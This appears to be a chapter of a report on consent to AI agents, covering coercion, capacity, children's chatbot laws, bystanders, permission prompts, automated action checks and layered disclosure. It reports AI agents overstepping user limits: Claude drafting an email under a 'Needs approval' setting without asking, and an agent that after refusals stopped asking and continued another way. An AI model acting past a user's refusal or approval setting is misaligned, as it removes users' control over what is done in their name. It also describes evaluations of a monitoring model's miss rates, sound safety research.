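Helen Marsh is a capable adult who installed an assistant without being pressured, and she could have kept answering the parents herself. But some people would lose a job or a service if they refused to deal with an AI agent. Others can't follow what they are agreeing to, or don't know that an agent is reading their messages. Better notices would help most of them very little.

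### Coercion, manipulation and having no alternative

Coercion works by threat. A robber who says "your money or your life" has no right to keep the money he is given. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive when it is wrong to make it and it leaves the other person no reasonable choice but to accept. A surgeon coerces a patient if he withholds pain relief she has a right to until she joins his trial, but not if he refuses to operate unless she accepts an anaesthetic.

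A manipulator gets around a person's judgement without threatening them. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on chatbots and children, says that dark patterns in California law include any interface whose design substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. The analysis quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general applied the term to chatbots' flattery. It also cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. Users came to trust the flattering models more, which could make them more likely to accept what such a model proposes next.

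A person may also have no acceptable alternative even if nobody has threatened or manipulated her. A patient with a burst appendix may die without surgery, yet surgeons rightly treat her agreement as valid. In Dazed's *Welcome to the tech consent crisis* (2026), Helen Hester of the University of West London argues that people cannot meaningfully consent when refusing would cut them off from work, communication and political life. Taken literally, her argument would also invalidate the appendix patient's consent. But the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis, whereas a company may have removed the alternatives itself and may then demand things unrelated to the service.

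### An employee, a caller and a companion's user

Suppose Farida Aziz's employer tells her to let an agent read her work email and draft her replies, or find another job. Employers can usually choose the tools their staff use, so this may be an ordinary instruction that doesn't depend on her consent. If the agent also estimates her mood from her messages, the employer is probably demanding something it has no right to, and her agreement doesn't give it that right. European data protection regulators think employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they fear the consequences of refusing. An employer should therefore justify the agent on other grounds instead of relying on consent.

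Helen needs to reschedule her mother's scan, and the hospital has replaced its telephone desk with an agent that keeps a transcript of every call. She can validly agree to let the agent change the appointment, much as the appendix patient can agree to surgery. But the hospital doesn't need to train software on the transcript to reschedule a scan. If it makes her accept both together, it is using her need for the scan to get her permission for the training. It could ask about training separately, after confirming the new date, and keep staff available by phone for callers who don't want to use the agent.

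Owen Pryce now talks every night to a companion app, and has told it about the illness he hides from his wife. The company emails him to say that he must let it use his chats for advertising or lose the companion on Friday. His attachment doesn't automatically invalidate his agreement. People who love their dogs validly agree to large vet's bills. But the vet didn't create that love in order to charge for it, whereas Owen's company may have encouraged his attachment in order to profit from it. If the companion itself begged him not to leave, that would be manipulation. He would be freer to refuse if he could keep the companion on the old terms, or at least had a few months to save his chats and get used to the idea of losing it. Many people could face a choice like his. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that a fifth of American adults under thirty get emotional support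 from chatbots.

### Capacity for one decision at one time

Owen can understand the email, even if he finds it hard to refuse. Someone without capacity can't make the decision at all. In 1988 Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described four abilities relevant to capacity: communicating a choice, understanding the information, appreciating how it applies to one's own situation, and reasoning about it. A person may have these abilities for one decision but not for another. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity therefore depends on whether someone can make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that a person lacks capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't.

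Suppose Helen's mother has early dementia. She may be able to decide whether she wants an assistant to read her letters aloud. Deciding whether to let it pay bills from her savings is harder, because she would have to keep several amounts in mind and compare them. She might manage this in the morning but not in the evening. A company that made a single judgment about her capacity for all decisions could either take away choices she can still make or accept her "yes" to anything.

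Acute distress can remove capacity for a few hours. A man who has just learned of his brother's death may be unable to weigh an offer that he could assess easily a week later. A company that knows about his distress can wait before asking him for new permissions.

A company that provides an AI agent usually can't know whether a user has the capacity to consent. A doctor who doubts a patient's capacity can ask her to explain the treatment in her own words, come back after lunch or speak to her daughter. The company sees only text, and "yes please" looks the same whether the user or her daughter typed it. The quality of the writing is a poor guide to capacity, because someone in a manic episode may write fluently and a capable person may misspell words and repeat questions.

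Software could look for signs of impairment, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose 2 per cent of users lack the capacity for a certain decision, and the software flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 180 who lack capacity and 490 who don't, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would have capacity. It would also have to analyse everyone's messages for signs of illness before they had agreed to it. A flag might be a reason to offer a simpler explanation or more time, but a poor reason to refuse someone a service.

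### Children and companion chatbots

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that nearly half of nine-to-twelve-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, and that nearly three-quarters of children had used a chatbot by thirteen (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). Fewer use them as companions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 16 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

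The figure was higher in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, in which 33 per cent said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with a companion must have had human friends too. Gallup and Pew asked different questions of different groups, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that companion use is growing.

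Parents often don't know that their teenagers use chatbots, so they can hardly give informed permission for it. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 64 per cent of American teenagers told Pew they used chatbots, but only 51 per cent of parents said their teenager did. If the parents and teenagers came from the same families, at least 13 of every 64 teenage users, or about a fifth, had a parent who didn't report it.

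Older privacy laws rely on parents to consent for children. In the United States, online services that are aimed at children or know a user is under 13 must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the child's data. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent needs a parent's permission for children under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13.

By September 2026, twelve American states had each passed a law on companion chatbots, but only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's law imposed no extra duties towards minors. The table sets out California's current law and two stricter laws that the governors of New York and California signed in the autumn.

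| Law | When it applies | How it deals with age | Some of its rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Covers users the company knows are minors | Reminders to take a break every three hours; measures against sexually explicit content |
| New York, signed 28 October 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Companies must check ages | Bans on twelve kinds of feature, including encouraging self-harm |
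| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Most duties from 1 July 2027 | Companies must determine every user's age or protect everyone | Memory off by default; risk assessments; a crisis protocol |

SB 243, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, limits those duties to a user "that the operator knows is a minor". A company that doesn't ask about age can therefore avoid many of them. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the new law closes this gap. Phones and app stores will tell an app which of four age brackets a user belongs to. On the web, where there may be no such signal, California's proposed rules would let companies estimate age from a face or check an identity document, but not rely on users to state their own age.

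Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Unlike most consent defaults, its rules on chatbot memory protect a child when the parent does nothing. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent actively agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The signed law also turns memory off by default.

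### What a parent's permission can do

Some states require a parent's consent before a minor can download an app, and in July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block one state's app-store law while an appeal continued, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors Privacy in 2026*. Parents have authority to decide for young children because they are supposed to act for the child's good and usually know the child well. But they may understand the chatbot no better than Owen did when he assumed it would forget his chats, and they can't predict what it will say to their child.

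Two failed bills in South Carolina would have let a parent's consent override restrictions on manipulative features, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. This would have misused parental consent, because a feature is just as manipulative after a parent agrees to it. Parents can reasonably decide other questions, such as whether a twelve-year-old should have a homework helper that remembers her work.

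Parental control also reduces children's privacy. Research on families who shared an AI account found that parents read their children's histories, screened their prompts and required them to ask permission. This may suit a nine-year-old, but a sixteen-year-old may want to ask privately about contraception or her father's drinking. She may also understand the decision well enough for her own agreement to matter.

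Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers better parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and blanket bans, which could cut children off from useful tools. Age checks do burden adults, who may have to prove that they are not children. New York's law reduces that burden. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer a method that doesn't use government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. But parental controls help only children whose parents know about the chatbot and set up the controls.

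Outright limits also protect the other children. California has imposed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for under-16s, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. But such limits are hard to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that New York's bans leave it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The governor, Kathy Hochul, said that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. That could prevent a chatbot from exploiting a girl's depression, but also from remembering her nut allergy when she asks for a recipe.

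### Correspondents and bystanders

Helen's assistant reads what her pupils and their parents write, though they never agreed to anything. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on situations like this in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and September 2026, screened 3,470 records and read 237 papers in full. Forty-eight qualified, and searches of Google Scholar and of citations added ten more. Each paper had to show how an assistant designed for one person could create an identifiable risk when someone else became involved.

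The researchers divided the 58 papers into 118 "risk instances", each linking an assistant, another person and a particular risk. For 94 of these, the paper had its own evidence, such as an experiment or interviews, while the other 24 rested on argument. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the risks and only proposed one for 70. The remaining 16 had no response at all. The responses were of five kinds:

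| Aim | Example that researchers have tested | Example that they have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people apart | Speaker recognition with a separate memory for each person | Memory that records who said what to whom |
| Keeping information separate | Filters that keep other people's voices from reaching the model | Time limits on stored memories |
| Coordinating a group | Assistants that ask one another for missing information | Showing whose preferences a plan left out |
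| Controlling who gives orders | Extra approval for consequential actions | A right to veto the AI's proposals |
| Giving affected people a say | Cropping camera images before upload | Live consent, visible recording signals and opt-outs |

These counts show what researchers have studied, not how often people come to harm, and 30 of the 58 papers were preprints. Researchers have also written least about the people who have the least control. Chen and colleagues coded 123 roles for people other than the main user, and only 23 were for people who did not deal with the assistant directly. Even in the camera system that was tested, the user confirmed the upload and the people in the picture had no say.

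A correspondent's consent isn't always necessary. A parent who writes to Helen about a lesson expects Helen to use the message, and probably wouldn't object if Ruth, the human secretary, opened it. The assistant can arguably read it for the same purpose. But a parent who mentions that her son will miss Thursday because he is seeing a psychologist hasn't agreed to let a company store that information or train a model on it, and Helen can't agree for her. The review also describes agents that can combine messages, calendars and documents to draw sensitive conclusions about people the user knows.

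Researchers have proposed visible signals for bystanders, such as a light on recording glasses. A light gives people information but not much choice. Someone who notices it in a park can walk away, but a passenger on a full train can't, and neither can a carer working in the wearer's house.

An opt-out would give bystanders more control, but to recognise the people who had opted out, the glasses would first have to analyse their faces or voices. Chen and colleagues warn that devices that adapt to their surroundings may similarly need to observe more in order to protect people. Researchers have tested filters that recognise only the owner's voice and discard the rest, which avoids much of this problem. But such a filter wouldn't work for software that takes the minutes of a meeting, which has to record what everyone says.

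### Patients who don't know that software assessed them

A patient has more at stake than a passer-by, and may know just as little. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa whose results can lead to action without any human having to review them. They describe three cases:

- In Tanzania, tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce. An early study measured its accuracy at 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In other words, given one person with tuberculosis and one without, it would rate the first as more suspicious about 84 per cent of the time.
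- In Zambia, researchers showed that AI could detect diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis well, but did not examine what patients knew about it.
- In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones ask people about their symptoms and advise them whether to seek care. For some users, this may be the main basis for deciding whether to see a doctor.

Brown and Yamoah say that patients do not learn of the software's role and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They did not interview patients or inspect clinics, and part of their evidence is that published studies don't mention disclosure, which doesn't show whether staff told patients. They present their proposals as hypotheses for others to test. Their claim that nothing obliges clinics to tell patients is better supported, because they found no enforceable requirement in the three countries' national strategies.

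They propose that clinics tell patients about the software in plain words and in their own language, let them ask for human review, and explain the result in a way they can follow. A health worker could tell patients about the software in a sentence or two. A patient whose only alternative is that nobody reads the X-ray can still validly agree, much as someone with a burst appendix can validly agree to surgery.

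Human review is harder to provide, since many clinics use the software because they have no radiologist. Even if patients had a right to ask for review, some of the worst mistakes would go unnoticed. A man whose tuberculosis the software overlooks will hear that his lungs look clear, so he has little reason to want a second opinion, and he may go home and infect his family. To find such errors, somebody has to check a sample of the negative results routinely.

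### When individual consent cannot do the job

The man's family never had an X-ray, so nobody could have asked for their consent, but they depend on the software's accuracy as much as he does. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) point out in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that developers have little opportunity to inform people they never deal with. In other cases there are too many people to ask. Suppose everyone had an assistant that had to ask for consent from each person who wrote to its user. If everyone heard from 200 people a year, everyone would get about 200 requests a year, and would probably answer them the way they answer cookie banners.

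People in the same place may also disagree. If each passenger in a train carriage independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a recording, the chance that none of n passengers objects is 0.95ⁿ. That is 36 per cent for 20 passengers and under 5 per cent for 60. A rule that required everyone's consent would in effect ban recording in crowded places, and any weaker rule would allow it over somebody's objection. Legislators or the railway have to decide what people may record on trains, because passengers can't settle it individually.

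The same is true when a company can't tell who lacks capacity, or when a user has no realistic way to refuse. A rule that an assistant may use a correspondent's message only for the task it concerns would protect the boy who sees a psychologist, and nobody would have to ask his mother. A rule against using conversations about illness for advertising would protect Owen however attached he was to his companion, and would protect Helen's mother even if the company didn't know she had dementia. Such rules would take some choices away from capable adults, including any who would gladly trade their data for a cheaper service. That is easier to justify when a rule bans uses that few people would knowingly accept than when it bans something many people want, such as a companion that remembers them.

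## Asking permission before each action

Matt Robb would have had a chance to stop the buyer's visit if Muse had asked him first. A permission prompt is a request to allow or deny one action, shown while an agent is working. It gives the user far less to think about than a page of terms and appears when the decision matters. For a capable adult with time to answer, it looks like the best chance of valid consent to an agent's actions. But this works only if people read the prompts, and a busy agent may produce hundreds in a day.

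### From a proposed action to a remembered answer

When the model proposes an action, such as sending an email or changing a file, the software around it first checks a set of rules to determine whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the software asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees a description of the action and presses a button to answer. The answer may apply only once, or the software may remember it and stop asking about actions of that type.

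Permission prompts often describe actions poorly. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, lists user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompts gave the command but not its effect on the user's files. A one-line command can start a long script, and anyone who approves the line also approves everything in the script.

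Remembered answers can cover much more than the user had in mind. Suppose Helen Marsh's assistant asks to email a parent to say that Thursday's lesson has moved, and she presses "Always allow", thinking only of messages about lessons. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Options, Not Clicks* that many agents attach such a permission to the tool, whatever the tool is used for. Helen's click could then cover any email to anyone with any attachment, including her mother's bank statements.

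Li and colleagues built a system that offers narrower permissions, such as attaching files from one folder for one recipient, and asks again when an action falls outside them. In a trial, 16 people gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with the narrow choices as with the usual "Always Allow". The trial was small and the researchers were testing their own system, but the result makes sense, because people have less reason to worry about a lasting permission if they can see its limits.

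It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If Helen won't let her assistant open a letter from the hospital, she may be refusing access to only that letter or to anything about her mother's health. Salerno and colleagues want developers to let users specify how far a refusal extends.

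### Earlier evidence from Android phones

Some early research on whether people read this kind of request studied phone users. In 2011 Android showed a list of permissions whenever someone installed an app, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched others install an app in person. In both studies, about 17 per cent looked at the permissions. Ten of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person didn't know the list existed.

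The online survey also asked three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 3 per cent of people got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers contained at least one right option. Many users had a rough idea of what they were permitting but were wrong about its limits.

Three people told the researchers they used to look at the permission list but had stopped. About nine in ten apps showed permission warnings, so repetition may have made these people pay less attention to them, an effect called habituation. Still, a fifth of those interviewed could describe a time when the list had led them to cancel an installation.

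An agent's prompt has an advantage over the Android permission list because it describes what the agent is about to do, not everything an app might ever do. But an agent's user may see fifty prompts in an afternoon, far more than the one list per app that an Android user saw.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of whether they read the prompts, because most of the requests are probably harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a user who approved everything without reading.

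Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer can reject a safe plan because she would rather build the software another way.

To measure attention, researchers need a request that people clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

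Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic also tested the same commands with an automated check, in which a second model reviews what the agent is about to do. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction from Anthropic's figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
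| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the tester and the check had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check would have stopped alone.

A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent on this test, so the real check's false alarms matter too. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions in the work of the company's employees, so the high score probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

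Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, perhaps by working faster.

Other reasons for caution are that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support its decision to replace prompts with the automated check, and that the testers were not working on their own projects. People may take more care over files they need. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was meant to be obvious. Real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

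People do much better when they expect danger. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. In over 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were being tested. The players and the commands differed from Anthropic's, so the two catch rates are not directly comparable. Still, it is easier to stay alert when threats are frequent than when a month may pass without one.

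Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission prompts, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how closely people read, much as patients overrate their understanding of consent forms.

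### The chance of catching every dangerous request

One approval can be enough to lose a folder of photographs, so the user needs to catch every dangerous request, not just most of them. If a reviewer catches each one with probability p, and each catch is independent of the others, then the chance of catching all k of them is

p × p × … × p = pᵏ

With the overall rates from Anthropic's study, this gives:

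| Dangerous requests | Chance that a person catches them all | Chance that the check blocks them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 70% |
| 10 | About 2 in a billion | 31% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic. Someone who has missed one dangerous request is probably not reading the others either, and a check that gets one command wrong is likely to get similar ones wrong. The chance of catching every request is therefore higher than independence implies. In the extreme case, 13.6 per cent of people would catch every dangerous request and the rest would catch none, so the chance of catching them all would stay at 13.6 per cent however many there were. For three requests, the chance of catching all of them is probably between 0.25 and 13.6 per cent for a person, and lower if attention fades, and between 70 and 89 per cent for the check.

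Even the better reviewer isn't reliable enough over a long period. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of ten independent dangerous requests, it would need about a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. Users therefore also need protection that limits the harm from a mistaken approval. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed kept backups or ran the agent in an environment where it couldn't reach anything important. Helen could get similar protection by giving her agent a payment card with a low limit.

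### Rules written in advance

A standing rule is a user's advance instruction that the software may take a type of action without asking, must ask first, or must never take it. In principle, standing rules solve the problem of repeated requests, because the user can decide once, when she isn't in a hurry, and the software applies her decision from then on.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, included buying $12 travel insurance and reading the user's private messages.

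In the first of three designs, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants began by writing standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Asked every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
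|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who answered every time (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Unlike Anthropic's check, the model in this study never blocked overreach itself, so the figure for automated review also reflects people's own refusals.

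The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. A rule of "never" for private information would have prevented two cases of overreach without blocking anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it. They could not have known what "never" would block when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

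These participants were then asked to approve the overreaching actions, and they approved two-thirds of those they were asked about. Of the group's 245 cases of overreach, 148 went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of these themselves, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan could not establish why this group approved more than the others did. Having chosen "ask", they may have felt that they had already been careful.

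Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later put all new recruits in the standing-rules group to make it larger. Among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned, the gap between standing rules and asking every time was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits did not create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group, and equal chances would have put about 31 there. A shortfall that large is unlikely to be luck. More people may have given up before finishing that version, and those who stayed may have been more inclined to say yes.

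Users who approve an action they didn't ask for may also not be making a mistake. Nearly all participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. An agent should check before doing something its user didn't ask for, and a user who reads a plain description and says yes has probably given valid consent. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

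Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle some example actions. People in the standing-rules group were later prompted about 56 overreach actions matching examples to which they had answered "never", and, worryingly, they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but others may just have found it easier to say yes once the assistant was waiting for an answer. The three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is weak evidence of how well a company's prompts protect her.

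Rules might work better if they were narrower. Yan suggests that after several approvals of messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. Helen could confidently say "always" to replies about lesson times for her current pupils, though she might hesitate to say it for all email. But Salerno and colleagues point out that people also approve out of habit or in a hurry, so the software shouldn't treat a run of approvals as proof of what she wants.

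Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with some 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This can be sensible when the work is easy to undo. It wouldn't have helped Robb, who didn't know there was anything to interrupt.

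### Permissions that users could not see or take back

Even a user who reads every prompt depends on the software to do what the prompt says. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether it did, using five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They granted each agent a few permissions if any were available, gave it tasks, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

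Researchers who tested Cowork found no way within the app to revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but the old one stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when they reopened it. The only remedies they found were changing the computer's own settings, where available, and uninstalling the app. Someone who lets an agent delete files while tidying up one afternoon has agreed to that access only for the afternoon. People who join a research trial are told they can withdraw at any time, and a software permission should be at least as easy to end.

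Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", which any user would take to mean that Claude would ask first. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes created an email draft under this setting without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless and they had asked for an email, but they had also chosen a setting that should have left the decision to them, and Claude made it without telling them. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't insist on being asked. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

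ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that came under a permission and didn't let them approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permissions for users to set. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can create an appearance of control while users' actual control shrinks. Companies change these products often, so they may have fixed some of these faults since.

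Academic designs had different weaknesses. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Many tried to spare users the work, sometimes by having software predict their answers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards, and two of these allowed it only between sessions. Letting people change their minds later is central to dynamic consent, but most of these researchers seem to have treated permission as something a user gives once.

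### Whether an automated check ends the user's consent

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back to manual approval. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

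For most users the check is probably safer than manual approval. Besides the planted-command study, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted-command study, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

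In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to critical systems.

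When a model approves each action instead of the user, the user no longer consents to each one, but many of the approvals this replaces had little value as consent. Even Millum and Bromwich's undemanding account of consent requires a person to know what she is being asked to permit. Someone who presses "allow" on her sixtieth prompt without reading it knows only that she is permitting something. For users like her, the model's check improves protection and removes very little valid consent.

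A user can also consent to the arrangement as a whole, as a patient authorises her surgeon without approving each stitch. A programmer who reads about the automated check and turns it on has given similar consent. But Anthropic made the check the default, so many people will start using it without having chosen it. Users who had set no preference get a notice in the product, but clicking past it is about the same kind of consent as Helen gave to her terms of service.

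The check still depends on the user's wishes, because it is instructed to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. The user's original request therefore sets the scope of her consent, and a model interprets that request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it might treat approval of one action as covering a similar one later. If Helen told her assistant to "sort out Thursday", a check could make the same mistake and let the assistant refund a parent's fees.

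A safety check also can't protect choices that have nothing to do with danger. Suppose a pupil's father has just died and the family is behind with its fees. The assistant drafts a polite reminder that is accurate, harmless and within its instructions, so the check doesn't stop it. But Helen would want to write to the mother herself, or say nothing about money for a few months. Even a good safety check can't replace every prompt, because prompts also let people decide what others do in their name, and Helen can't decide that unless she is asked.

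An agent could rely mainly on the check to detect danger and ask the user only about the few actions she would want to decide herself. Each prompt could explain in plain words what will happen, whom it will affect and, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, whether the user can undo it. If Helen's assistant takes forty actions a day and asks about all of them, she will reach her fiftieth prompt on the second day. If it asks only about payments and sensitive messages, perhaps two a day, she will reach it after nearly four weeks. Anthropic measured the fall in attention within single sessions, so it is not known whether prompts spread over weeks would reduce attention in the same way.

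## Layered disclosure

Even if Helen Marsh's assistant asks her only about payments and sensitive messages, she won't learn from its prompts how long the company keeps her letters or whether it earns commission on her journeys. The privacy policy may contain the answers, but she won't open it. Layered disclosure is meant to get the most important facts to her anyway. The company puts a few of them in a short notice, links each to a fuller explanation, and keeps the complete policy underneath. It can repeat a fact when it becomes relevant, for example by showing "some of these companies pay us" above a list of trains. Unlike a permission prompt, this reminder doesn't pause the task until Helen answers.

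### Three kinds of short notice

Microsoft, IBM and several other large companies had layered privacy notices by 2005, according to McDonald, Reeder and colleagues in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. European data protection regulators encouraged the practice. Under their 2018 guidelines on the GDPR, the first layer should state who the company is, why it uses the data, what rights people have, and which uses would affect them most or surprise them. The guidelines also recommend "just-in-time" notices, which appear when someone is about to hand over a particular piece of data.

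Companies choose the wording of their layered notices, whereas a standardised label requires them all to answer the same questions. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a label for each app in its store, covering 14 types of data and six uses. Google introduced a similar label in 2022, which developers also fill in.

A third version comes from the American rules for most federally funded research, which since 2019 have required consent forms to open with the key information most likely to help people see why they might or might not want to take part. A software company that followed this rule would have to give Helen reasons to refuse the assistant, which it has little incentive to volunteer. But the rule doesn't guarantee understanding. The three-page form that Emanuel and colleagues tested followed a key-information template, and its readers did little better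 than readers of the original form.

### Faster reading and poorer answers

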